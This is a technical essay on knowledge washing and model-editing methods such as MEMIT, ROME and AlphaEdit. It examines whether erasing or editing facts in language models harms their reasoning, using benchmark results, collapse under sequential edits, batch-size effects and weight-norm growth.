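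ARC-Easy consists of school-level, multiple-choice science questions. For example, a question might ask what a worldwide rise in temperature is called, with "global warming" among the options. The Easy set contains questions that standard algorithms answered correctly, while questions meant to need more than retrieval or word association went into a separate Challenge Set. ARC-Easy is therefore mostly a test of science knowledge, and it doesn't meet Wang and colleagues' definition. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* classifies ARC as mainly a reasoning benchmark, but that label covers both sets, and the paper classifies SciQ, another collection of science questions, as mainly a knowledge benchmark.

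### How much the models lost

Guessing scores 25% on the four-option tests, so only the part of a score above 25% reflects any ability. After the largest wash, GPT-J's ARC-Easy score fell from 62.3% to 59.5%. Its margin over guessing fell from 37.3 points to 34.5, about 93% of the original margin. LAMBADA has no options to choose from, so its guessing score is close to zero. Here is the same calculation for all three tests.

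| Scores in per cent, before and after the Wiki-Latest wash | GPT2-XL | Margin kept | GPT-J | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 51.2 → 46.6 | 91 | 68.3 → 65.7 | 96 |
| HellaSwag | 50.9 → 48.7 | 91 | 66.3 → 64.5 | 96 |
| ARC-Easy | 51.1 → 49.8 | 95 | 62.3 → 59.5 | 93 |

Even if the doubtful GPT-J figure for ARC-Easy is right, these are modest losses of between 4% and 9%.

The HellaSwag losses could be more serious than they look. GPT2-XL scored 26 points above guessing, but if it resembles Pythia 1B, only about 11 of those points depend on reading the scene. Erasing the facts lowered its score by 2.2 points. If all of that loss came from those 11 points, the model lost about a fifth of what the test was supposed to measure.

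Averaging the three tests also mixes different kinds of damage. When MEMIT erased the same Wiki-Latest facts from GPT-J, the model lost 3.3 points on ARC-Easy and at most 0.3 on each of the other two, which looks like a loss of science knowledge. GPT2-XL instead lost 2.2 points on LAMBADA after MEMIT and gained 0.7 on ARC-Easy. Yet the averages fell by similar amounts, 1.2 points for GPT-J and 0.8 for GPT2-XL.

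### GSM8K and the floor effect

Wang and colleagues ran one test that fits their definition of reasoning well, a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. A typical problem gives the number of clips someone sold in April, adds that she sold half as many in May, and asks for the total. The model has to produce the number itself rather than pick it from a list. The researchers reported the GSM8K results in an appendix and left them out of the average because the scores were on a very different scale.

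Under the more lenient of two scoring rules, GPT2-XL solved 27 of the test's 1,319 problems (2.05%) before the Wiki-Latest wash and 28 (2.12%) after it. GPT-J solved 56 (4.25%) before and 50 (3.79%) after.

These scores barely moved, but they had almost no room to fall. This is a floor effect: a test can't reveal much harm to an ability that the model hardly had. The standard errors in the paper show how much harm could have gone unnoticed. For GPT-J they are 0.56 points before the wash and 0.51 after. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

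√(0.56² + 0.51²) ≈ 0.76 points.

GPT-J's score would need to drop by about twice that, or 1.5 points, to stand out from chance. Since it started at 4.25%, the model could have lost about a third of its ability undetected. For GPT2-XL, the threshold is 1.1 points, which is more than half of its score. Both runs used the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem might be more sensitive, but the paper gives only totals.

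A stronger model would make the same test informative. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Qwen2.5-3B, which has only about twice as many parameters as GPT2-XL, scores 79% on GSM8K. At that level, even a drop of about 3 points, or 4% of the score, would be noticeable.

Wang and colleagues tested only the two GPT models because MEMIT's public code works well only for those, and they considered fixing it for Llama 2 unrelated to their own method. That was fair for a paper introducing a method, but the two models could hardly do mathematics, so the results provide very little evidence about mathematical reasoning.

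### Which losses count

A washed model may get a question wrong because it lacks a deleted fact, because it lacks a related fact that nobody meant to delete, or because it can no longer use facts it is given. Only the last is a loss of reasoning as Wang and colleagues define it.

A model can fail multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts, because it lacks one of the facts rather than because it reasons badly. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking who Ryan Reynolds's birthplace was named after. The model has to recall that Reynolds was born in Vancouver and that the city was named after George Vancouver. If the erasure removed the fact of his birthplace, the model should fail this question, however well it reasons. A right answer would suggest that the fact survived. Researchers who study model editing often use MQuAKE, a benchmark of such questions,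 and a low score on it after an erasure may only mean that the erasure worked.

Related facts are harder to judge because some of them should be erased too. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group from the developers of LaW, argues that forgetting should extend to rephrased and reversed versions of a fact and to conclusions one step away from it. The group tested 15 unlearning methods and found that the models still recalled paraphrased answers and kept the target facts in their middle layers. By this standard, erasure is incomplete if a model forgets Reynolds's birthplace but can still list him among the actors from Vancouver, and it goes too far if the model also forgets where other actors were born. Forgetting those other birthplaces would be damage to knowledge, as would most of any drop on ARC-Easy.

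A test that measures reasoning separately has to include every fact the model needs in the prompt. For example, the prompt could contain a paragraph about an invented actor, city and city founder, followed by the same two-step question. The wash can't have deleted those facts, because the model never had them. Of the tests behind LaW's average, LAMBADA comes closest to this, but it rarely requires combining two facts.

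### The best reply

A defender of LaW could still argue that broad damage would have shown up first in word prediction. The edited matrices process every token the model reads, so an edit that disrupted the model's general workings should also have made it worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity would show that decline however weak the model already was, because it has no upper limit. Wang and colleagues found only a small rise in perplexity on web pages.

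Their other results give this reply some support. With the budget β set to 0.5, the zsRE wash cut GPT2-XL's LAMBADA score by 45%, while its margins over guessing on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy shrank by about a third. The gap was wider with ME-FT, one of the fine-tuning methods. After ME-FT erased the zsRE facts, GPT2-XL fell from 51.2% to 38.8% on LAMBADA but stayed at about 51% on HellaSwag and rose to 54.7% on ARC-Easy. Part of the LAMBADA drop may have occurred because ME-FT trains the model to output the end-of-text token, and a model that stops early can't predict the next word. Still, word prediction seems to be a more sensitive measure than HellaSwag or ARC-Easy.

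The reply makes a general collapse very unlikely, but it is less convincing about reasoning. Perplexity on web pages averages over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict from the words just before them. After the Wiki-Latest wash, GPT2-XL's perplexity rose by about 9% on the web pages but by 25% on the final words of LAMBADA passages, which Paperno and colleagues chose because people need the whole passage to guess the final word. The damage to GPT2-XL was therefore greater where the prediction depended on more context. For GPT-J, the rises were about 12% and 16%.

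Small errors also add up over several steps. If a model gets each step of a five-step calculation right 98% of the time, it gets 90% of the calculations right. If the rate per step falls to 95%, it gets only 77% right. A change of that size might hardly affect average perplexity, particularly if few tokens in ordinary text belong to calculations.

### A test that could decide the matter

A better experiment would start with a model that reasons well and ask it the same questions about real and invented things. SynthWorlds provides most of the material. Gu and colleagues took connected triplets from Wikidata and generated two matching sets of documents, one with the real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They wrote 1,200 multi-hop questions in both versions. Because the questions come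 from triplets, an experimenter could erase exactly the facts that the real-name questions need.

Each question can be closed-book, so that the model has to rely on its weights, or open-book, with the relevant documents in the prompt. In the original experiments, the models' closed-book scores were about 20 on a 100-point scale of word overlap for real names and near zero for invented ones, which confirms that stored knowledge was no help with the invented names. After a wash, the four combinations should behave as follows:

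| Names | Documents in the prompt | If the wash removed only facts | If it also damaged reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | No | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |
| Real | Yes | Stays the same or falls slightly | Falls |
| Invented | No | Stays near zero | Stays near zero |
| Invented | Yes | Stays the same | Falls |

The last row matters most, but the first is also necessary. If the facts remain in the model, an unchanged open-book score is no evidence that reasoning can be separated from factual knowledge.

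A fall in the last row could also mean that the model had become worse at reading. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check this. It turns 100 Wikipedia excerpts into templates, replaces the names, numbers and dates with fictitious ones, and includes 12 questions for each. Some questions need arithmetic, reasoning about time or other inferences, while others only require finding a statement in the text. If erasing facts lowered the scores on inference but not on finding statements, the damage would be to reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.9% on the fictitious version, which leaves room for a drop, but the check would first require an erasure method that works well on that model.

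The real-name scores need more careful interpretation. All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested did worse on reasoning questions when the replacement changed the answer, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, even though the text contained everything they needed. They rarely gave the original real-world answer by mistake, so they weren't simply reciting it. Familiarity seems to help models reason about a text in some less direct way. If so, erasing the facts perfectly might slightly lower open-book scores on real names, by making familiar people unfamiliar, without harming reasoning. Gu and colleagues found no advantage for real names when they supplied the documents, and some of their models did better with invented names.

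Experimenters should also avoid giving real people false biographies. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) found in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* that models often fall back on stored knowledge when a problem asks them to reason from different facts. A model with facts erased has less to fall back on, so its score on such problems might rise even if its reasoning had got worse. Tighidet and colleagues saw a related effect when they replaced names and numbers in a document with fictitious ones. Accuracy fell until they had replaced about half, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest.

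Finally, the tests should have the model write its own answers instead of choosing from a list. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, accuracy on mathematics and science questions fell by a median of about 35 points when "none of the above" replaced the correct option. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only about one point. Models evidently get many multiple-choice questions right by recognising the correct option, and a washed model could still do that after losing the ability to work out the answer.

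## What happens to general benchmarks as edits accumulate?

LaW's reasoning tests were few and mostly easy, and its two models could hardly do mathematics. Researchers who study model editing have run broader tests, some on much stronger models. They replaced facts instead of erasing them, but they often used MEMIT itself or its predecessor ROME. After a few hundred edits, many of their models could no longer answer anything.

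### Two warnings in January 2024

Until 2024, researchers mostly judged an edit by whether it worked, whether it carried over to paraphrases and whether other facts stayed the same. Two groups then studied how editing affected the rest of the model.

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, edited GPT2-XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 with facts from zsRE. They used ROME, MEMIT and two other methods, KN and MEND. KN looks for individual neurons tied to a fact and adjusts them, while MEND trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

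The edited models were tested on eight tasks: arithmetic word problems, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, two kinds of question answering, choosing the next line of a dialogue, summarising, picking out names, and judging sentiment. Every prompt contained the material the task needed, and even the questions labelled "open-domain" came with a passage. A missing fact is therefore unlikely to explain a fall in these scores.

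When facts were edited one at a time with ROME, scores fluctuated and drifted downwards as the edits accumulated. A single KN edit reduced scores nearly to zero on all eight tasks. Gu and colleagues also edited facts in batches with MEND and MEMIT. Scores mostly fell as the batches grew, so editing all the facts at once did not remove the problem.

The paper that introduced RECT attributes the decline in general task scores to updates that change the weights too much. RECT keeps the 40% of an update's entries that are largest relative to the weights they change and sets the rest to zero. It kept more than 94% of the editing success and preserved most task scores better than the full updates did, but the paper leaves open whether it would still help after many more edits.

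Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tracked the decline more closely in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They edited GPT-J and GPT2-XL one CounterFact fact at a time and, about every ten edits, tested the models on four yes-or-no tasks covering sentiment, paraphrase, entailment and grammar, with 200 examples each.

With ROME, the scores fell slowly at first. Then a single edit ruined the model, which lost its earlier edits, could not be edited again and failed all four tasks. This happened after as few as 100 edits in one sample of facts and as many as 1,000 in another. Gupta and colleagues call this a disabling edit. The same edits also broke fresh copies of the model when applied first. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. ROME's sudden failures therefore came from particular facts that it handled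 badly, and not from the number of edits alone.

Models edited with MEMIT lasted longer. GPT-J broke down after about 1,400 single edits. The edit that triggered the breakdown did no harm when applied first, so here the damage had built up over the earlier edits. Until then, GPT-J kept its scores on the four tasks while its accuracy on neighbouring facts fell steadily, so it lost knowledge before skills, at least on tasks this easy. GPT2-XL did worse, losing the ability to detect paraphrases long before it collapsed.

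### From a few dozen edits to a few hundred

Later in 2024, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, ran a larger comparison on newer models. They too applied CounterFact edits one at a time. They used four main benchmarks:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects.
- BBH, which Li and colleagues list under world knowledge, consists mostly of reasoning puzzles.
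- CommonsenseQA has questions about everyday life with five possible answers.
- GSM8K has the grade-school word problems that were too hard for LaW's models.

These are the scores in per cent for two 7-billion-parameter base models:

| Model and edits | MMLU | BBH | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unedited | 45.9 | 40.0 | 59.2 | 14.4 |
| 50 with MEMIT | 45.7 | 39.3 | 59.1 | 15.1 |
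| 100 with MEMIT | 44.3 | 37.7 | 53.7 | 9.9 |
| 500 with MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 with ROME | 27.0 | 28.4 | 20.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 with ROME | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Mistral, unedited | 62.3 | 56.7 | 69.5 | 40.0 |
| 50 with MEMIT | 62.1 | 56.3 | 69.5 | 39.7 |
| 100 with MEMIT | 24.6 | 7.7 | 31.8 | 1.7 |
| 500 with MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 with ROME | 38.6 | 38.4 | 41.9 | 16.7 |
| 100 with ROME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

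Neither model shows much damage after 50 MEMIT edits. After 100, Mistral is severely damaged but Llama 2 still mostly works, and after 500 both score zero on every benchmark.

Li and colleagues made 10,000 sequential edits to Llama 2, Mistral and GPT2-XL with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a close relative of MEMIT. The models then answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters, a collapse the paper calls the "muting effect". Such a collapse can bring an MMLU score to zero, which forgetting alone can't do, because a model that had lost every fact but still named one of the four options would get about 25%.

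The zeros appear because these four benchmarks require the model to write its answer. The safety tests in the same experiment, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options, so a model that can no longer write an answer still gets a score. After 100 ROME edits, Llama 2 scored zero on MMLU, but its TruthfulQA score had risen from 25.2% to 27.3% and its ToxiGen score from 42.8% to 49.8%. Many of the collapsed models scored exactly 43.3% or 56.7% on ToxiGen. These two figures add up to 100%, presumably because each of these models gave every item the same label. LaW's HellaSwag and ARC-Easy tests can also give a score to a model that can't write an answer.

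### One word problem, step by step

Li and colleagues tracked Llama 2's answers to one randomly chosen GSM8K problem as edits accumulated. In the problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The unedited model calculated 180 downloads for the second month and 126 for the third, then added all three months to get the correct total, 366.

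| Edits | Answer after MEMIT | Answer after ROME |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 366 | 366 |
| 50 | 306 | 9 |
| 100 | 126 | Meaningless output |

With MEMIT, the model still calculated 180 and 126 correctly at every stage, but after 50 edits it left the first month out of the sum, and after 100 it gave the third month's figure as the total. It could still do the arithmetic but no longer did what the question required. All the numbers were in the prompt, so a missing fact did not cause these errors.

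A single problem can be misleading, though. After 50 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 got this problem wrong, but its score on the whole test was slightly higher than before editing. The decline came between 50 and 100 edits. Llama 2 solved about 190 of the 1,319 problems before editing and about 130 after 100 edits, a drop far too large to be chance.

### Do all abilities suffer equally?

When Li and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama 2, the model's score fell by 32% on GSM8K, 9% on CommonsenseQA, 6% on BBH and 3.5% on MMLU. These uneven losses don't fit their conclusion that editing harms a model's different abilities to roughly the same extent. If knowledge and reasoning were separable, and editing affected only knowledge, a knowledge test like MMLU should have lost more than a reasoning test like GSM8K.

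These percentages exaggerate the contrast, so the margin over guessing is again a fairer measure. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, 20% on CommonsenseQA and 0% on GSM8K. BBH mixes tasks with different guessing rates, so the next table omits it.

| Share of the margin over guessing lost, in per cent | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 MEMIT edits | 32 | 14 | 8 |
| Mistral, 100 MEMIT edits | 96 | 76 | 100 |
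| Llama 2, 50 ROME edits | 71 | 99 | 90 |
| Mistral, 50 ROME edits | 58 | 56 | 64 |

Arithmetic clearly fails first only in the first row. With ROME, Llama 2 kept more of its arithmetic than of its other abilities, and Mistral lost similar shares of all three. The correction is imperfect because a damaged model may write something that isn't one of the options and so score below the guessing rate. Still, the order of failure seems to depend on the method and on how far the damage has gone.

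The first row may be the most relevant to knowledge washing because it shows light damage, before the model breaks down. At that stage, Llama 2's MMLU score had barely changed, but the model solved a third fewer word problems. LaW's tests could have missed a similar loss.

### Results that depend on the model

PMET seems harmless on Llama 2 but not on Mistral, a model of the same size. After 1,000 edits, Llama 2 scored 45.7% on MMLU and 13.2% on GSM8K, close to its scores before editing. On Mistral, ten edits cut CommonsenseQA from 69.5% to 37.9% while MMLU and GSM8K held up, and 20 edits took all four benchmarks to zero. GPT2-XL scored zero after 50 edits.

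A benchmark score that barely drops can also mean that an editor did very little. Li and colleagues measured general abilities, but not how many of the edits had worked. In their experiment, MEND left Llama 2 unharmed after 1,000 edits, but this may be because few of the edits lasted. Gupta and colleagues had found that GPT-J lost its earlier MEND edits almost at once.

GPT2-XL looks robust under MEMIT for a different reason, which is that it had no ability to lose on MMLU or GSM8K. After 1,000 edits it scored 21.0% on MMLU, the same as before, and 1.5% on GSM8K instead of 1.4%. Its BBH score, which began at 3.8%, halved. The results do show that GPT2-XL hadn't collapsed, unlike Llama 2 and Mistral, which had stopped giving answers by 500 edits. A model that gave no answers would have scored zero on MMLU.

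Li and colleagues also report, based on the Pythia family, that larger models withstand editing better, but their ROME figures show no such trend. After ten edits, the MMLU score was 25.5% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 22.7% for 2.8 billion, 1.9% for 6.9 billion and 2.6% for 12 billion. The MEMIT scores for the two middle sizes are identical, so one set is probably a copying error.

The claim that instruction tuning slows the decline holds for Llama 2 but not for Mistral. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2's chat version scored 18.5% on GSM8K, down from 20.3%. Mistral's instruction-tuned version scored zero on every benchmark, while its base version scored 24.6% on MMLU. The ROME and PMET scores for the Llama 2 chat model are nearly identical to the base model's from the first edit onwards, so they may belong to the wrong model.

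### Newer models and harder tests

Few developers of editing methods had looked for this kind of damage. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, reviewed the original experiments behind 12 methods. Only the experiments for AlphaEdit, a later variant of MEMIT with a constraint meant to protect existing knowledge, included general-purpose tasks, and none of the 12 methods had been tested on a model trained for reasoning.

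Even one edit can disturb other knowledge in newer models. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, edited medical facts into Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, then asked off-topic questions that each model had previously answered correctly. On one of their two question sets, Llama 3.1 8B got 65% of these right after a MEMIT edit and 87% after an AlphaEdit edit. Some decline was likely, because the earlier correct answers included lucky guesses that any small change could upset. The gap between the two methods is harder to explain by lucky guesses.

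Several members of the 2025 benchmarking team then tested reasoning directly in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026). They edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Before editing, the model scored 83.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, which was high enough for a large drop to be measurable. The other tests included AIME, a contest for strong school students; GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions; and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

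| Accuracy in per cent | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.4 | 83.2 | 28.8 | 46.1 |
| ROME, 10 edits | 31.0 | 82.2 | 18.7 | 43.3 |
| ROME, 100 edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RECT, 10 edits | 33.0 | 83.6 | 20.2 | 44.7 |
| RECT, 100 edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND, 10 edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, 10 edits | 36.6 | 85.2 | 25.8 | 45.5 |
| AlphaEdit, 100 edits | 35.3 | 81.4 | 24.8 | 45.8 |

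After ten ROME edits, the model had lost one point on MATH-500 and about three on MMLU-Pro, so mathematics did not fail first here. By 100 edits, the model had no ability left on either test. RECT, a method designed to prevent this damage, delayed it only slightly. Ren and colleagues report that RECT's average on the mathematics tests fell by 8.4 points after ten edits, but that average includes a score of 33.02 on AMC, another mathematics contest, which is identical to the AIME 2024 score. The other methods that left the model working scored between 66 and 70 on AMC, so the 33.02 is probably an error, in which case the true fall is much smaller.

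AlphaEdit is the exception. After 100 edits, the model solved nine fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a difference that could be due to chance. Its GPQA-Diamond score fell by four points, but the unedited model had scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

AlphaEdit did less well on facts. After sequential zsRE editing of the same model, 46% of the edits had worked, and accuracy on unrelated questions had dropped by about half, from 15.5% to 8%. The model's mathematical ability stayed intact. The separability hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the model answered few of the unrelated questions correctly before the edits, and the loss was an unintended effect of AlphaEdit.

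The result also varies with the model. Ren and colleagues found that AlphaEdit kept less than 1% of its sequential zsRE edits on Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B, in both settings they used. Their results also strengthen the doubts about PMET. It left Llama 3.1 8B partly working after the full set of zsRE edits, but only 6.5% of the edits had succeeded.

### Edited models with the facts in front of them

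In another experiment, which resembled an open-book test, Ren and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B, then retrieved up to three relevant facts from a text store and put them in the prompt. Some questions were about the new fact itself, while others tested its consequences, for instance by using another name for the subject, reversing the relation or requiring a further inference.

| Accuracy in per cent, with retrieved facts in the prompt | The fact itself | Its consequences |
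|---|---|---|
| Test after 100 edits: unedited model | 95.0 | 42.9 |
| MEMIT | 94.0 | 37.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.0 | 38.4 |
| ROME | 0 | 0 |
| Test after 1,000 edits: unedited model | 84.8 | 46.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 85.3 | 29.5 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 |

The ROME and MEMIT models scored zero even with the answer in the prompt, which confirms that their collapse is not a loss of stored facts. After 1,000 edits, the AlphaEdit model could retrieve a fact from the prompt as well as the unedited model, but it lost more than a third of its score on questions about the fact's consequences.

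This could be damage to reasoning that a mathematics test after 100 edits was too early to detect. It could also be damage to knowledge, because some of these questions require the model to recall a second fact. Supplying every fact in the prompt, as SynthWorlds does, would show which it is.

### How much of this applies to deletion?

Nearly all of these experiments wrote new answers into a model, and most of the answers were false. Erasure has a different aim, but MEMIT, which LaW builds on, uses the same update for it, with end-of-text as the new answer. This complicates the tests, because an erased model that outputs nothing when asked unrelated questions may have collapsed, or it may have learned to stop too readily.

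The choice of models is a larger concern. MEMIT, applied one fact at a time, broke different models at very different points:

| Model | Still working after | Collapsed by |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50 edits | 500 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 edits | 500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 edits | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | About 1,400 edits | 2,000 |
| GPT2-XL | 1,000 edits | 10,000 |

Different groups produced these figures with different settings and tests, so small differences between them mean little. The Llama 3.1 figure is also uncertain, because the model failed by 500 edits in Ren and colleagues' retrieval experiment. But the two models that withstood the most edits are the two on which Wang and colleagues tested LaW, so their success may be partly due to the choice of models. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown how far the results apply to much larger ones.

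Whether the edits are made one at a time or in bulk probably matters most. After Li and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT2-XL one after another, the model produced only empty or random output. When Wang and colleagues used MEMIT to erase about 18,900 facts from the same model in bulk, its average test score fell by less than a point. The number of facts changed can't explain the difference, because the bulk edit changed nearly twice as many.

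## Why do some mass edits spare a model and others destroy it?

The schedule is only one of the differences between the LaW experiment and the experiments that ended in collapse:

| | LaW | Experiments that ended in collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | All facts in one batch | Many updates, often one fact each |
| Aim | Erase true answers | Write in new answers, mostly false |
| Protection of old keys | λ from 20,000 to 100,000, by model and fact set | Settings vary between groups |
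| Models | GPT2-XL and GPT-J | Mostly Llama and Mistral |
| Tests | Word prediction and multiple choice | Broader, often with written answers |

### One batch or many

The clearest test of the schedule comes from Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They used MEMIT to correct 1,000 of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers and varied only the batch size. MEMIT did best with all the corrections in one batch and got sharply worse as the batches shrank. When the corrections were made one at a time, the model gave none of the new answers and got every unrelated question wrong too. Even with a single batch, the model gave fewer than 30% of the new answers, and the experiment did not test general abilities.

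*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* seems to find the opposite. It made 4,096 edits to one layer of the same model, in batches of 1 to 4,096 facts, and concluded that very large batches degrade the model more than a series of smaller ones, with 1,024 the best size. If that degradation meant damage to general abilities, LaW's single batch would be the riskier choice.

But the study measured only the edits and their effect on facts about similar subjects. The single batch of 4,096 had the lowest edit success, though larger batches better preserved those neighbouring facts. The two-input memory in the worked example showed that a sequence changes the weights more than a batch does, because each update protects the weights left by the previous one, and nothing pulls them back towards the original. The best batch size, 1,024, may also be an artefact, because the experimenters tuned λ only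 for batches of that size.

Large batches can work poorly when several facts have the same subject. Those facts share a key, so the edit may have to fit several answers to it. *MEMIT-Merge* reports that MEMIT's success rate fell to 46% with only five such facts in a batch. Erasure should have less of this problem because every fact gets the same new answer.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) tested a case between the extremes in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. They made 10,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT in 100 batches of 100. Afterwards, GPT2-XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 94% of the edits, and Llama 2 7B did so for 81%. When Li and colleagues gave each fact its own update, both models had collapsed by 10,000 edits, Llama 2 long before. So the number of updates seems to matter more than the number of facts.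 But Llama 3 8B scored only 49.7% with the same batches of 100, about what random guessing between two answers would give.

The schedule matters for fine-tuning too. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* attributes fine-tuning's poor reputation as an editing method to training on each fact until the model learns it before moving to the next. Going through all the facts repeatedly in small batches worked substantially better. Yang and colleagues found that larger batches made fine-tuning worse, but they never returned to earlier batches. Revisiting old edits may therefore matter more for fine-tuning than batch size.

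### Erasure, protection and the model

No study appears to have compared erasing and replacing the same facts in the same model under otherwise equal conditions. The closest comparison is between MEMIT and LaW. LaW had lower reasoning averages, though it also erased more, so the comparison doesn't support Wang and colleagues' idea that removing associations harms a model less than adding them.

Collapse is also easier to miss after erasure than after replacement. A replacement experiment exposes it because a collapsed model fails to give the new answers. A test of erasure checks only that the old answers are gone, so a collapsed model passes it perfectly.

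The effect of protection is better documented. LaW's test averages depended heavily on its budget β, and *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* varied λ for a batch of 1,024 MEMIT edits to Llama 3:

| λ | New answer preferred (%) | Same, for paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects unaffected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53.0 |
| 50,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 |
| 100,000 | 88.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 |
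| 500,000 | 43.6 | 39.8 | 87.1 |

Raising λ from 10,000 to 50,000 improved everything, including the edits themselves. Beyond that, more protection meant fewer successful edits. (The sweep also includes λ = 1 and λ = 10, but those scores match the paper's results for single edits to the last decimal, so they are probably copying errors.)

λ is in effect a count of old keys, and LaW's settings amount to between 2.5 and 26 old keys for every fact to erase. Meng and colleagues used 1.5 per edit in their batch of 10,000. Stronger protection probably helped LaW, but it can't be the whole explanation, because an edit to a single fact is weighed against thousands of old keys, and models still collapsed after a few hundred such edits.

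The model makes a large difference even when the schedule is the same. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, made 2,000 MEMIT edits to three models in batches of 100:

| Scores in per cent | CounterFact, new answer preferred | zsRE, new answers | zsRE, unrelated answers before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 98.6 | 94.9 | 27.4 → 30.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 94.7 | 79.2 | 24.2 → 26.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.7 | 34.6 | 31.9 → 18.5 |

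LaW's two models withstood this treatment, but Llama 3 did not. Some of this difference may come from the settings rather than the model. In the batch-size study, a search over all of Llama 3's layers found that layer 1 was the best to edit, but Gupta and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 when they used MEMIT on that model.

Differences in how studies test their edits are the hardest to correct for. Many editing experiments give the model the correct answer's earlier tokens as it answers and cut the output off at the correct length. When Yang and colleagues removed these aids and made the test more like normal use in other ways, the average success of single zsRE edits fell from 96% to 44%. Wang and colleagues let their models write ten tokens freely, so LaW's recall figures don't depend on these aids.

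### Overfitting and growing weights

Gupta and colleagues trace the damage to two steps of the editing procedure. One is the search for the value that makes the model produce the new answer, which continues long after that answer has become the most likely one. Before editing, Llama 3 8B gave facts it could recall an average probability of 49%. After editing, it gave an average of 77% to facts inserted with MEMIT and 99% to facts inserted with EMMET, a version of ROME that can edit in batches.

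The other is the growth of the edited matrices. A matrix's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures its overall size. The norm rose with every update. After thousands of MEMIT edits to Llama 3, it had grown more than tenfold, while the norms of unedited layers stayed the same.

A transformer's final hidden state is a sum of the outputs of all its layers, so if a few of those outputs become much longer vectors than the rest, they dominate the sum. Before editing, layer 8 of Llama 3 contributed about 1% of the total length of all these vectors. After 10,000 MEMIT edits it contributed almost 40%, and the five edited layers together contributed 85%. Gupta and colleagues use the term "importance hacking" for this effect, in which an edit succeeds partly by outweighing what other layers add, and eventually outweighs what the model needs for other tasks.

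Norm growth is unlikely to be the only cause. With AlphaEdit, a method described below, the norm only doubled, yet Llama 3 still lost general ability before 10,000 edits.

### The amplification argument

Ren and colleagues offer a more general explanation, in which small edits do disproportionate harm because some directions of the hidden states carry very weak signals. Take the hidden states at one layer for n inputs, subtract their mean, and put them in a matrix H. A singular value decomposition splits H into perpendicular directions u_k, each with a singular value σ_k that measures how much the hidden states vary along it. The typical size of the signal in direction u_k is

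σ_k/√n.

Suppose an edit changes a hidden state by Δh. Its component in that direction is c_k = u_kᵀΔh. Dividing the size of the change by the typical signal gives the relative change:

R_k = √n·|c_k|/σ_k.

For example, with n = 100, a direction with σ_k = 1,000 has a typical signal of 100, and one with σ_k = 1 has a typical signal of 0.1. A change of 0.2 gives R_k = 0.002 in the strong direction and R_k = 2 in the weak one, where the change is twice the typical signal.

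For a sequence of T edits, the total change in a hidden state is the sum of the individual changes, so the components add up as well:

c_k(T) = c_k,1 + c_k,2 + … + c_k,T.

If all of them have the same sign and an average size ε, the total is Tε. Then

R_k(T) = √n·Tε/σ_k = T·R_k(1),

so the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits.

The derivation rests on three assumptions:

- The singular values are very uneven, with a tail of weak directions.
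- Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation of its effect.
- The directions u_k stay put while the edits accumulate.

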